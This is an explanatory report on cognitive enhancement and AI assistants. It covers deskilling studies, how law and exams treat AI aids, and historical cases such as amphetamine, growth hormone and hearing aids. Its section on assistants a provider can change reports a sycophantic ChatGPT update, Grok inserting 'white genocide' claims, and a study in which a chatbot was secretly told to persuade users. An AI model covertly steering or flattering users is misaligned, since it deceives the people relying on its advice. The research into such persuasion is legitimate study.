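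A newer Norwegian study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) at least 5 millimetres across.

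| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate looked higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Experienced doctors neither gained nor lost significantly. The results are compatible with their odds of finding a polyp being anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher after the AI was removed. This range includes a modest loss, but not one as large as the 31% Budzyń and colleagues estimated for adenomas.

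Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, so they may have grown used to the software pointing out polyps. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study would also have missed any decline in spotting polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

Deskilling has to be weighed against the tool's benefit. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without. Patients at a hospital that always runs the software may be better off, even if their doctors would do worse without it. The loss of skill matters when the software fails, or when a doctor needs the skill to check its results.

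Erler and Müller make a similar point about everyday decisions. Someone with no interest in finance can reasonably leave retirement savings to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and never become a good investor. But they think a person who always followed a machine's advice on serious ethical choices, and could only repeat its reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of themselves. One proposed adviser would avoid this by asking questions and leaving the user to work out the answer, much like the guarded tutor in Turkey. Erler and Müller add that even an adviser that recommends a choice could enrich its user's moral thinking, provided the user weighs its reasons before deciding.

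### An aid that its provider can change

The company that runs an AI assistant can change it overnight for everyone, whereas a drug maker cannot alter a stimulant tablet that someone has already bought. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a few days because it had made the assistant flatter users and agree with them too readily. That August it removed several older models when it launched GPT-5, then restored one for paying subscribers after they complained. People who depend on an assistant can therefore find that it gives worse advice, or lose it altogether, as the owners of Second Sight's retinal implants lost support for their devices.

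Erler and Müller warn that a company might also slant its assistant's advice towards choices that benefit the company or its business partners. The slant could be political too. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed quickly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a subtler attempt at persuasion would work better.

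Researchers built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the topic came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. Other participants had an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks of the study, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

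Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of attitudes, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, but only about a tenth the size of the open one. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so some of it may have faded.

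Covert persuasion had little effect, partly because the opportunity seldom arose. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Even on people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. Participants assigned to the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they had used it as much as everyone else during the study.

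A determined company might do better, because Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. But they chose a topic on which few Americans have firm opinions, so a covert campaign about abortion or a presidential election would probably achieve less.

The small covert effect is less reassuring for people who use an assistant to make decisions, such as which medicine to take or how to invest, because they raise the subject themselves. In a separate test closer to that situation, part of the same study, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secretly been told to favour social media in some conversations and to be balanced in others. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

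Persuasiveness also varies between companies' models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, in which AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and Grok the least. The model that wins users' trust by explaining things well may therefore also be the one most able to mislead them.

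Any slant has to appear in what an assistant writes, so Velez and colleagues think independent auditors could detect it by asking the assistant the same questions over time. Erler and Müller suggest certifying AI advisers, as some professions certify human ones, and designing them to give detailed reasons for every recommendation. Auditing will be harder if assistants tailor their answers to each user's history, because an auditor may not get the same advice as a particular customer.

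## Which rules reach AI used as an aid to thinking

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law on cognitive augmentation. The rules for an AI assistant depend largely on what its maker claims about it and on who acts on its output. Schools, examination boards and employers usually decide whether someone may use it for a particular task.

### One assistant, three claims

Suppose a company sells a chat assistant that breaks large tasks into steps, sends reminders and helps a distracted user return to work. The company could advertise the same software as a treatment for ADHD, a way to improve focus, or help with work.

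In the United States the first claim makes the assistant a medical device, and the company would probably need the FDA's authorisation to sell it. In 2020 the agency authorised a video game called EndeavorRx as a prescription treatment for children aged 8 to 12 with ADHD. In the main trial, 348 children played either EndeavorRx or a word game for four weeks. Those who played EndeavorRx improved more on a computer test of attention, but ratings of their symptoms improved no more than the other group's.

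The second claim requires no trial. In 2016 Congress took software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" out of the definition of a device, provided it is unrelated to disease. The FDA interprets this exclusion generously in *General Wellness* (2026). Companies may claim to improve concentration, problem-solving, multitasking, decision-making, logic or learning capacity. These cover most of what cognitive augmentation means. The product must also be low risk, and a chat assistant has none of the physical risks the FDA mentions. The agency adds that being covered by this policy does not establish that a product is safe or that it works.

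The third claim does not mention health, so the assistant is ordinary software. The FDA gives the example of a phone app that switches on a light. The app is a medical device if the company promotes it to doctors for examining patients, but not if the company sells it to illuminate objects in general. Makers of general assistants are careful about such claims. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it stated that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

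All three claims still have to be truthful. In 2016 Lumos Labs, which sold the Lumosity brain-training games, agreed to pay $2 million to settle charges of deceptive advertising. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the company had claimed without adequate evidence that its games improved performance at work and school, delayed mental decline in old age, and reduced the effects of conditions including ADHD. This enforcement comes after the product is on sale, and only if the commission brings a case.

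European device law leads to much the same result. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to treat a disease or compensate for a disability, but not if it is for general purposes or well-being. An ADHD assistant that informed treatment decisions would be in class IIa or higher, so an outside body would have to assess it before sale. The EU's special rules for non-medical brain stimulators put a brain-stimulation headset sold to improve concentration in the highest risk class. Those rules do not cover software, so a chatbot sold for the same purpose is not in any device class.

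### Whether treatment always faces the stricter rules

A company that promises treatment usually has more to prove than one that doesn't, as with hearing aids and sound amplifiers. But the law makes several exceptions for software.

The FDA generally chooses not to enforce its device rules against low-risk software that helps patients manage a condition without suggesting specific treatments. Its examples include an app that offers people with diagnosed depression or anxiety a daily coping technique, and one that reminds patients to take their medicine. An assistant that helped adults with ADHD keep up routines they had learned in therapy might therefore escape review, even though it was for patients.

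The rules also depend on whether the user is a doctor. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that suggests ADHD medicines to a doctor can fall outside device law, but only if it works from ordinary medical information rather than scans or continuous sensor readings and the doctor can check the basis for its advice. A program that makes such recommendations to patients is a device. The FDA wants doctors to be able to check the advice because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. People who ask an assistant about a career or an investment are prone to the same bias, but device law does not protect them because their decisions are not medical.

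The FDA revised both policies in January 2026. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

Some American states regulate AI that acts as a therapist. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 1, 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for billing and, under certain conditions, for keeping notes, but they may not let it make treatment decisions, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. According to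 the state's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the law is meant to protect therapists' jobs as well as patients.

The Illinois law does not separate treatment from enhancement. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, and "improve" could include coaching a healthy person to stay calm or concentrate. But it exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so the company's claim matters here too. A company that offered the assistant in Illinois as therapy for ADHD would risk a penalty even if the FDA had authorised it, unless a court held that federal law took precedence. Selling it as a productivity tool would probably be safe. Utah's milder 2025 law lets companies offer mental health chatbots, but requires them to tell users that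 they are talking to AI and restricts what companies can do with users' information.

The rules that apply to software depend more on what its maker claims than on how risky it is. A person with undiagnosed ADHD who buys the assistant as a focus aid gets the same advice, with the same mistakes, as a patient who gets it as a treatment. A company that avoids the medical claim can't advertise to patients or ask insurers to pay, but it may not lose much. Akili, the maker of EndeavorRx, abandoned its prescription business in 2023 after insurers were slow to cover the game. The next year, the FDA authorised a non-prescription version for adults.

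### What the EU AI Act covers instead

The EU's AI Act classifies AI mainly by its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices and a set of high-risk uses that carry extra requirements for companies. An assistant that someone uses to help them think will usually fall into neither category. The high-risk rules apply mainly when an institution uses AI to judge people.

In education, AI that decides admissions, grades students or watches for cheating in exams is high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a learning companion for students with ADHD, dyslexia or autism is not high-risk if nobody uses it to determine grades, but a similar assistant is high-risk if its reports help a teacher decide final grades.

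The European Commission's *Employment* applies the same reasoning to work. A program that helps an applicant tailor a CV is not high-risk, but one that ranks CVs for a recruiter is. Software that assigns a law firm's cases according to how quickly junior lawyers answer emails and finish their work is also high-risk. The Commission published its fuller guidance, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), in May.

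Two of the bans could affect assistants. One forbids manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. A company might break this rule if its assistant secretly steered users into ruinous investments, but probably not if the assistant secretly steered them towards a sponsor's slightly more expensive headphones.

The other ban forbids AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm, so an assistant may still infer a worker's frustration from their words. The ban exempts uses for medical or safety reasons, which makes it more lenient towards treatment than enhancement. Illinois instead restricted treatment, by forbidding therapists to let AI detect emotions.

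Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate duties. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. Under a voluntary code of practice, these risks include harmful manipulation. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating a model, restricting its sale and fining the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require companies to find out whether their assistants make people better or worse at thinking for themselves.

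In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the current dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
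| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in education and employment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The last row matters for the first of the three claims. If the ADHD assistant needs an outside assessment as a medical device, it will also count as high-risk AI from August 2028. The Commission can limit requirements that duplicate existing product law, so the extra burden may be small.

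The EU blamed the delay partly on late technical standards, which are meant to set out how companies can comply. Only one had appeared by October 2026. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

The same law weakened the AI Act's one general duty about users' skills. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

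### Examination boards, universities and professions

These laws do not settle whether a student may use an AI assistant for an essay. In Britain the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards, bans AI in written exams but allows it in some coursework. Students may use it for research if the task allows internet access. They must name the tool, give the date and keep a copy of what it produced, and they earn no marks for passages it wrote. Presenting those passages as their own is malpractice, and a board can disqualify them for it.

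The University of Sydney forbids AI in supervised assessments unless the teacher allows it. Students have generally been free to use AI in other assessments since the second half of 2025, because the university accepts that it cannot enforce a ban on work done at home.

Professional bodies often permit AI in practice but forbid it in qualifying exams. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers may use generative AI if they understand its limits, check its output and protect clients' confidential information. The accountancy body ACCA announced that it would end most remote exams from March 2026, because cheating technology was developing faster than its own safeguards. The two policies are compatible because professionals who must check AI's work need to know the subject without its help, and the exam tests whether they do.

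### AI as a disability accommodation

Disabled candidates can often use software that others may not. British exam boards let some candidates have a computer read the paper aloud, and let some who cannot write legibly dictate to speech-recognition software. The aid must not supply the skill that the exam tests, so a computer may read out a mathematics question but may not explain what it means. Under this rule, an AI assistant could transcribe an essay but not plan it, although planning may be the hardest part for a student with ADHD.

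People must meet a diagnostic threshold to get accommodations, as they must for growth hormone. To get 25% extra time in British exams, a candidate with a learning difficulty usually needs at least one score of 84 or lower on a test of a skill such as reading speed, where the average is 100. On a standard scale, about one person in seven scores that low on any given test.

Like medical exemptions in sport, accommodations are easiest to defend when they remove a disadvantage without giving an advantage. Even extra time may not meet that standard. In 2013 Lawrence Lewandowski and colleagues found that college students without a learning disability gained at least as much from extra time on a reading test as those with one. AI assistants make this problem worse, since they greatly improved the work of both more and less educated people in the Argentine experiment. If only candidates with a diagnosis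 could use a capable assistant, many others would have a reason to seek a diagnosis.

Bans can also harm disabled students. If a class goes back to handwritten essays and only students with an accommodation may use a laptop, everyone can see who has one. An exam board can avoid both problems by giving the tool to everyone. The digital SAT, an American university entrance test, has a graphing calculator built in for all candidates. That works because the SAT is not mainly a test of arithmetic. It would not work with an assistant that could answer every question, because the exam would no longer measure what candidates can do themselves.

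### Employers that expect AI use

Workers may have to justify not using AI. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in April 2025 that using AI well was a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that year that he had fired engineers who, without a good reason, missed his deadline for adopting AI coding tools. Meta told employees that from 2026 it would consider what they achieved with AI in their reviews.

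Many workers feel this pressure. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and half of employees feared being left behind if they did not use AI. That fear is different from an employer's demand, and the survey predates most of these companies' announcements. Among employees who used AI, 57% admitted to concealing it in some way. They may have had good reason, since Jessica Reif and colleagues found in experiments with more than 4,000 people, published in 2025, that people judged colleagues who used AI to be lazier and less competent.

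In 2008 Greely and colleagues worried that employers might press healthy workers to take stimulants. A worker who objected could cite the side effects and the need for a prescription. Someone who would rather write reports without AI has a weaker case, because employers have always chosen the tools for a job and an AI assistant poses no direct risk to the body. The better objection is that people may learn less when AI helps them, as Shen and Tamkin's programmers did. If an employer sets targets that people can meet only with AI, the employer gets the extra output, but junior staff may lose the chance to learn skills they would need in another job.

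The AI Act does not stop employers from requiring workers to use AI. From December 2027, its high-risk rules should cover software that scores workers on how well they use AI, if the scores affect their pay or promotion. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the test is whether a system materially influences the decision, even if a manager formally makes it. A manager who only counted how often each person logged in to ChatGPT would apparently fall outside these rules.

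### Banning, permitting or redesigning assessment

The main argument for banning AI from assessment is that a grade should show what the student can do. Assisted work is a poor guide to that, since the Turkish students who had an ordinary chatbot did better than others during practice but worse in the exam.

A ban on AI is hard to enforce outside a supervised room. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers to online psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. Markers failed to flag 94% of the submissions and, on average, gave them higher grades than real students' work. Detection software can also flag human writing. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam, and on average the detectors labeled 61% of them AI-written.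 Newer detectors may do better, but a university that relied on one alone would still risk punishing honest students.

Those who would permit AI argue that students already use it and will need it at work. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 88% of British undergraduates said they had used generative AI for assessed work. When so many use it, an unenforceable ban puts students who obey it at a disadvantage. But if everyone may use AI for everything, it can narrow the gaps between people's work, as it did in the Argentine experiment. That is welcome if the aim is good work, although it makes grades a less informative measure of who understands the subject.

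Assessment redesign is meant to keep both benefits by setting the rules on AI separately for each task. Mike Perkins and colleagues created a scale that tells students how much AI they may use, from none to unlimited use. After British University Vietnam adopted it, AI-related misconduct fell and average attainment rose by 5.9%. But the university had no comparison group, and misconduct will fall when a university permits what it used to forbid. Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu argued in 2025 that such scales change only the instructions, since a student told to use AI just for planning can still have it write the essay. They recommend changing the task itself, for instance by having students explain their work in person.

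Oral exams take up a lot of teachers' time, but AI could reduce that. In late 2025 Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, had a voice assistant question 36 students about their projects, for about $15 in total. Most of the students who gave feedback agreed that it tested their understanding, but most also found it more stressful than a written exam. In the EU, an AI examiner whose marks counted towards a final grade would be a high-risk system.

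The evidence favours Sydney's approach of supervising the assessments that certify a skill and allowing AI in the rest. Supervision is the only one of these methods that reliably shows what a student can do alone. But it suits short tasks better than dissertations or long programming projects, which let students show abilities that a three-hour exam cannot measure. For longer work, examiners can question students about what they submitted, or accept that the grade measures what a student and an AI assistant can do together.

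## What the cases share and where they differ

Regulators and examination boards have had only a few years to see how their rules on AI assistants work. The seven medical cases go back decades, so their results are easier to compare. In the table below, "wide use" begins at the earliest sign that thousands of people without the original condition were using the product. The delays are estimates.

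| Case | First medical use | Years until wide use by healthy people | Gatekeeper | Main regulatory tool | Effect on use | Benefit in healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine | Early 1930s | About 10 | Prescriber | Production quota | Fell by about four-fifths, back at its peak by 2005 | Wakefulness, little else |
| ADHD drugs | 1950s (methylphenidate) | 50 at most | Prescriber | Quota and prescription | Misuse fell, prescriptions rose | Small |
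| Cosmetic surgery and botulinum toxin | First World War (surgery), 1989 (toxin) | None (surgery), 12 (toxin) | Surgeon or injector | Approval for each use | Kept rising | Clear for looks, uncertain for happiness |
| Growth hormone | Late 1950s | About 35 | Specialist and insurer | Height threshold, criminal ban | Stayed in the tens of thousands | A few centimetres in children, no better function in older men |
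| Testosterone | 1950s (approval) | About 20 (athletes), 50 (ageing men) | Prescriber, sports testers | Controlled substance, label limit | Fell after 2013, then recovered | Large for muscle, modest for ageing |
| Hearing aids and earbuds | About 1900 | Unclear, perhaps 90 | Fitter until 2022, now none for mild loss | Over-the-counter class | Few buyers so far | Barely tested |
| Brain stimulators and implants | 1997 (implants), 2008 (magnetic stimulation) | Unknown (headsets), not reached (implants) | None for many headsets, surgeon for implants | Highest EU risk class | Unknown | Small and inconsistent |

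### Patterns and their exceptions

All the drugs were used as treatments first, but some of the other cases did not follow that order. Surgeons performed cosmetic operations before the First World War, the first recipient of silicone breast implants had no disease, and earbuds were consumer goods before they were hearing aids. The delay before healthy people take up a treatment also varies too much to predict when they will take up a new one.

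Wider diagnoses helped most of the drugs spread. The maker of Benzedrine stretched mild depression to cover many everyday complaints, and sellers of growth hormone and testosterone found new patients among healthy short children and ageing men. Doctors extended the diagnosis of ADHD from children to adults, and the sociologists Conrad and Leiter (2004) note in *Medicalization, Markets and Consumers* that adults typically asked for the diagnosis themselves. Botulinum toxin is an exception, because the FDA approved it for frown lines without requiring anyone to call them a disease.

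Gatekeepers tended to approve requests when they earned more by doing so. Diet doctors, Done Global's prescribers and online testosterone clinics would have lost income by refusing, and a cosmetic surgeon both sells the operation and decides whether to perform it. Insurers lose money when they approve a request, and they were stricter about growth hormone than the FDA. But these incentives don't explain every outcome. Done used false paperwork to obtain millions of dollars from insurers, and most Americans with hearing loss did not have hearing aids even though the people who fitted them profited from each sale.

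The law often depended on what the seller claimed about a product. Such rules restricted companies more than users, since doctors could still prescribe most drugs off-label. They were usually stricter for companies that promised treatment, but Europe's rules on brain-stimulation headsets are stricter for those sold for enhancement. Amphetamine quotas applied regardless of the seller's claims.

The line between treatment and enhancement has lasted longest in decisions about payment. Examples include Botox, breast surgery and Viagra, which the FDA approved for erectile dysfunction in 1998. Viagra's maker, Pfizer, soon sponsored baseball and motor racing and used athletes in advertisements, which widened the market to men with mild or occasional problems. Conrad and Leiter report that some large insurers refused to cover the drug without an extra charge. Others limited how much they covered,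 with one plan paying for four tablets every 30 days and another for eight. A man with a prescription could buy as many more as he could afford, at about $10 each. Hearing aids are an exception, because traditional Medicare will not pay for them even as a treatment.

Users seem to have responded to what they could feel or see. The size of the benefit does not explain which products spread. Testosterone builds muscle much more reliably than stimulants improve thinking, yet millions of healthy people have taken each. Amphetamine lifts mood within hours and botulinum toxin smooths a forehead within days, while growth hormone takes years of injections to add a few centimetres and appears to have the fewest healthy users of any drug in the table.

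### Which tools changed use

Only the production limit on amphetamine was followed by a large fall in use that lasted many years, though other changes probably contributed. The limit's greatest weakness is that the government raises it as medical demand grows. *Amphetamines*, an article on the recent rise in prescribing, puts US production at about 7.9 tonnes in 2006 and the quota for 2021 at 25.3 tonnes. A production limit therefore does little to stop healthy people from getting the drug through a diagnosis.

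The criminal ban on distributing growth hormone has had no measured effect. The steroid law also made possession a crime, but it did not end non-medical use either.

The height threshold for growth hormone worked better, though specialists were not the only reason. Conrad and Leiter cite a national survey of 534 paediatric endocrinologists, published in 1996, in which 94% had prescribed the hormone in the previous five years to children without a deficiency. But Conrad and Leiter's figures suggest that only about 13,000 such children were taking it in 1994, when some 1.8 million American children counted as short. Treatment cost about $20,000 a year, and insurers would not pay for children without a deficiency. The testosterone threshold limited use much less, partly because so many older men may fall below it.

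The two device rules are recent, and their effects are harder to judge. Few Americans have bought over-the-counter hearing aids, so removing a gatekeeper is not enough to create wide use. Nobody knows how many headsets Europe's strict device class has kept off the market.

Sport has the strictest rules, but its tests miss most doping. The rules also apply only to competitors, and most steroid users are recreational lifters who don't compete.

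Overall, limiting supply or withholding payment restrained use more than asking someone to judge the user's purpose. The 1992 limit on silicone breast implants is a partial exception, because it depended on purpose but also cut off the ordinary supply. The evidence is thin, since each tool was used in only one or two of the cases, and growth hormone, at $20,000 a year, might have stayed rare under any rules.

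### Treatments that were expected to spread

The table includes these cases because healthy people took up the treatment or companies hoped they would. It cannot show how often treatments turn into enhancements, because it leaves out the many treatments that never attract healthy users. Schleim and Quednow (2018), in *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate?*, give the example of insulin, which people with diabetes need but which would harm people without the disease.

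Schleim and Quednow also argue that writers have exaggerated the shift in ADHD drugs. From 2013 to 2016, the United States produced more methylphenidate and amphetamine each year than in all of the 1990s, which made enhancement look increasingly common. But in the best surveys, non-medical use is often well below 10%, and Schleim and Quednow found no evidence that it had risen in 20 years. They conclude that the extra pills went mostly to people with prescriptions, though some of those people may have been healthy. Non-medical use may once have been more common. *Neuroenhancement as Instrumental Drug Use* cites a 1966 survey in which 44% of 208 medical students had taken amphetamine at least once.

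A better test of the pattern is to look at treatments that were widely expected to spread but did not. In the 1990s the leading candidates were antidepressants. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer wrote in *Listening to Prozac* (1993) that the drug made some patients "better than well". He had coined the term "cosmetic psychopharmacology" for using drugs to move people from one normal state of mind to another that they preferred, such as from melancholy to assertiveness. But Kramer was describing patients, so his reports could not show what Prozac would do for someone who had never been ill.

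*Do Antidepressants Cure or Create Abnormal Brain States?* states that antidepressants do not appear to lift mood in healthy volunteers, but most trials were too short to find an effect. The drugs take weeks to work in patients, yet by 2007 researchers had run 135 studies that gave healthy people a single dose. Of 75 trials with repeated doses, only 17 lasted more than two weeks. Reviewers who pooled 14 studies that measured mood over time found an improvement that grew as the trials went on. But many studies did not report their figures, especially those that found no effect, so the true effect may be smaller. Common side effects included nausea, poor sleep and drowsiness.

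Antidepressant use grew, but mainly as treatment. Paxil entered a crowded market for depression drugs, so its maker, now GlaxoSmithKline, also sought approval for anxiety disorders. The FDA approved it for social anxiety disorder in 1999, and bus-stop posters read "Imagine Being Allergic to People". Paxil's product director said every marketer dreams of finding "an unidentified or unknown market". Conrad and Leiter report estimates that between 3% and 13% of people had the disorder, with higher figures where researchers applied the criteria less strictly. Some shy people who would once have counted as healthy therefore took Paxil as patients. There is little sign that large numbers of people took antidepressants without a diagnosis, the way students take Adderall.

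Donepezil is a clearer example of a treatment that did not spread. Doctors prescribe it for Alzheimer's disease because it slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, a chemical that brain cells use in forming memories. Yesavage, Mumenthaler and colleagues (2002), in *Donepezil and flight simulator performance*, tested it on 18 licensed pilots with an average age of 52. The pilots first practised a complex series of tasks on seven simulated flights of 75 minutes each. Nine then took donepezil daily for 30 days while nine took a placebo, and all of them flew two more tests. The donepezil group's scores hardly changed, while the placebo group's fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The drug seemed to help pilots keep a skill, but it did not make them fly better than they had after training.

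The title of the American Academy of Neurology's press release, *Alzheimer's Drug Improves Pilots' Performance on Tests* (2002), blurred that distinction. In *Generating genius*, Wade, Forlini and Racine (2014) examined how 27 press articles and 22 bioethics articles then described the trial. All but one of the accounts of its results presented the drug as beneficial, and some writers called it a "smart pill". Yesavage and colleagues had warned against reading the trial as support for wide use by people without dementia, but only four of the press articles and one of the bioethics articles mentioned any of the trial's limitations. It is also debatable whether the trial tested enhancement, since one of its aims was to see whether the drug could offset the effects of ageing on pilots.

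Five other small trials gave healthy people repeated doses of donepezil, with inconsistent results. One found that memory for words improved, while two found that memory for events temporarily got worse. Wade and colleagues note that there are no strong data on how many healthy people take donepezil, unlike for stimulants. Many might, but surveys would probably have shown it if donepezil were as popular as Adderall.

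Healthy people showed so little interest in donepezil and Prozac because neither drug had a quick effect that they would notice and like. Strict law does not explain it, since neither is a controlled substance in the United States and doctors may prescribe both off-label, so they should be easier to obtain than Adderall. A student on Adderall feels more awake the same evening, even if the essay is no better, whereas someone who takes donepezil for a month may notice only nausea. Cochlear implants and deep brain stimulation have strong effects, but so far they offer healthy people no benefit that would justify surgery.

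A weak gatekeeper is not enough to turn a treatment into an enhancement, because healthy people also have to want it. This explanation fits the known cases, but it was formed after the fact. A proper test would follow every drug and device that regulators approved in a given decade and count how many gained healthy users.

### Markets, bans and the demand for enhancement

Peter Conrad argues that markets now drive medicalisation more than doctors do. In the account he wrote with Leiter, biotechnology companies and consumers push medicalisation forward, while insurers restrain it. Doctors still write the prescriptions, but they have less say over what counts as a medical problem. A new drug cannot medicalise a trait unless someone promotes the diagnosis. When insurers refuse to pay for a treatment, some people pay for it themselves, as many couples do with in vitro fertilisation. Insurers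 can therefore limit who gets a treatment without changing the belief that the trait needs treating. Metapsychology's review of Conrad's later book, *The Medicalization of Society*, adds that consumers help to widen diagnoses, since insurers will not pay for a problem that has no medical label.

The "low T" campaign fits this account closely, as do Paxil and the marketing of amphetamine for mild depression. In the case of growth hormone, the checks on wider use worked. The account explains less about the truck drivers and athletes who took drugs without wanting a diagnosis. It also doesn't explain hearing aids well, because manufacturers had a large market of people with a recognised condition, but most of those people did not buy them.

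Maxwell Mehlman, an American law professor, is more concerned with what governments should do, and argues in Issues in Science and Technology against banning enhancements. Muscle built with steroids outlasts the drug, so a ban that stopped people from benefiting would have to punish use as well as sale. Officials would need to test ordinary citizens the way sports bodies test athletes, and check whether patients with a legal prescription were really ill. Mehlman thinks this would be too expensive and invade privacy too much. A ban would also prevent benefits such as more alert drivers and surgeons with steadier hands.

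Mehlman would manage enhancements instead. The FDA would collect data on off-label use at the manufacturers' expense, and would keep restricting promotion so that companies had a reason to seek approval for enhancement. Employers and coaches would be liable for injuries they caused by pushing people to use dangerous products. Mehlman also imagines a pill that improved thinking so much that its users took the best university places and jobs. He would have the government subsidise it for people who could not afford it, even if this only preserved existing differences in ability, because a society where only the rich could buy such an advantage might not remain democratic.

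Botulinum toxin is the best case for this approach, because the limit on advertising led to trials while leaving customers free to choose. The poor results of the growth hormone ban and of drug testing in sport also support Mehlman. Amphetamine is harder for him to explain, because use fell sharply after the 1971 quota without anyone testing citizens. The data he wants would also be hard to collect, even if the FDA did the monitoring itself, because healthy customers often do not return for follow-up, as one maker of breast implants found.

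Conrad and Mehlman differ most over where demand comes from. Mehlman starts with competent adults who want something and need reliable information about it. Conrad argues that companies may have helped create that want. The students who took Benzedrine in 1936 and the first people to have Botox for wrinkles wanted the effect before any company advertised it, so Mehlman's remedy of reliable information suits them. It suits a man less well if he asks for testosterone because a company's quiz persuaded him that falling asleep after dinner is a symptom. Better evidence about the drug would help him, but limits on advertising the condition would more directly address why he asked for it.
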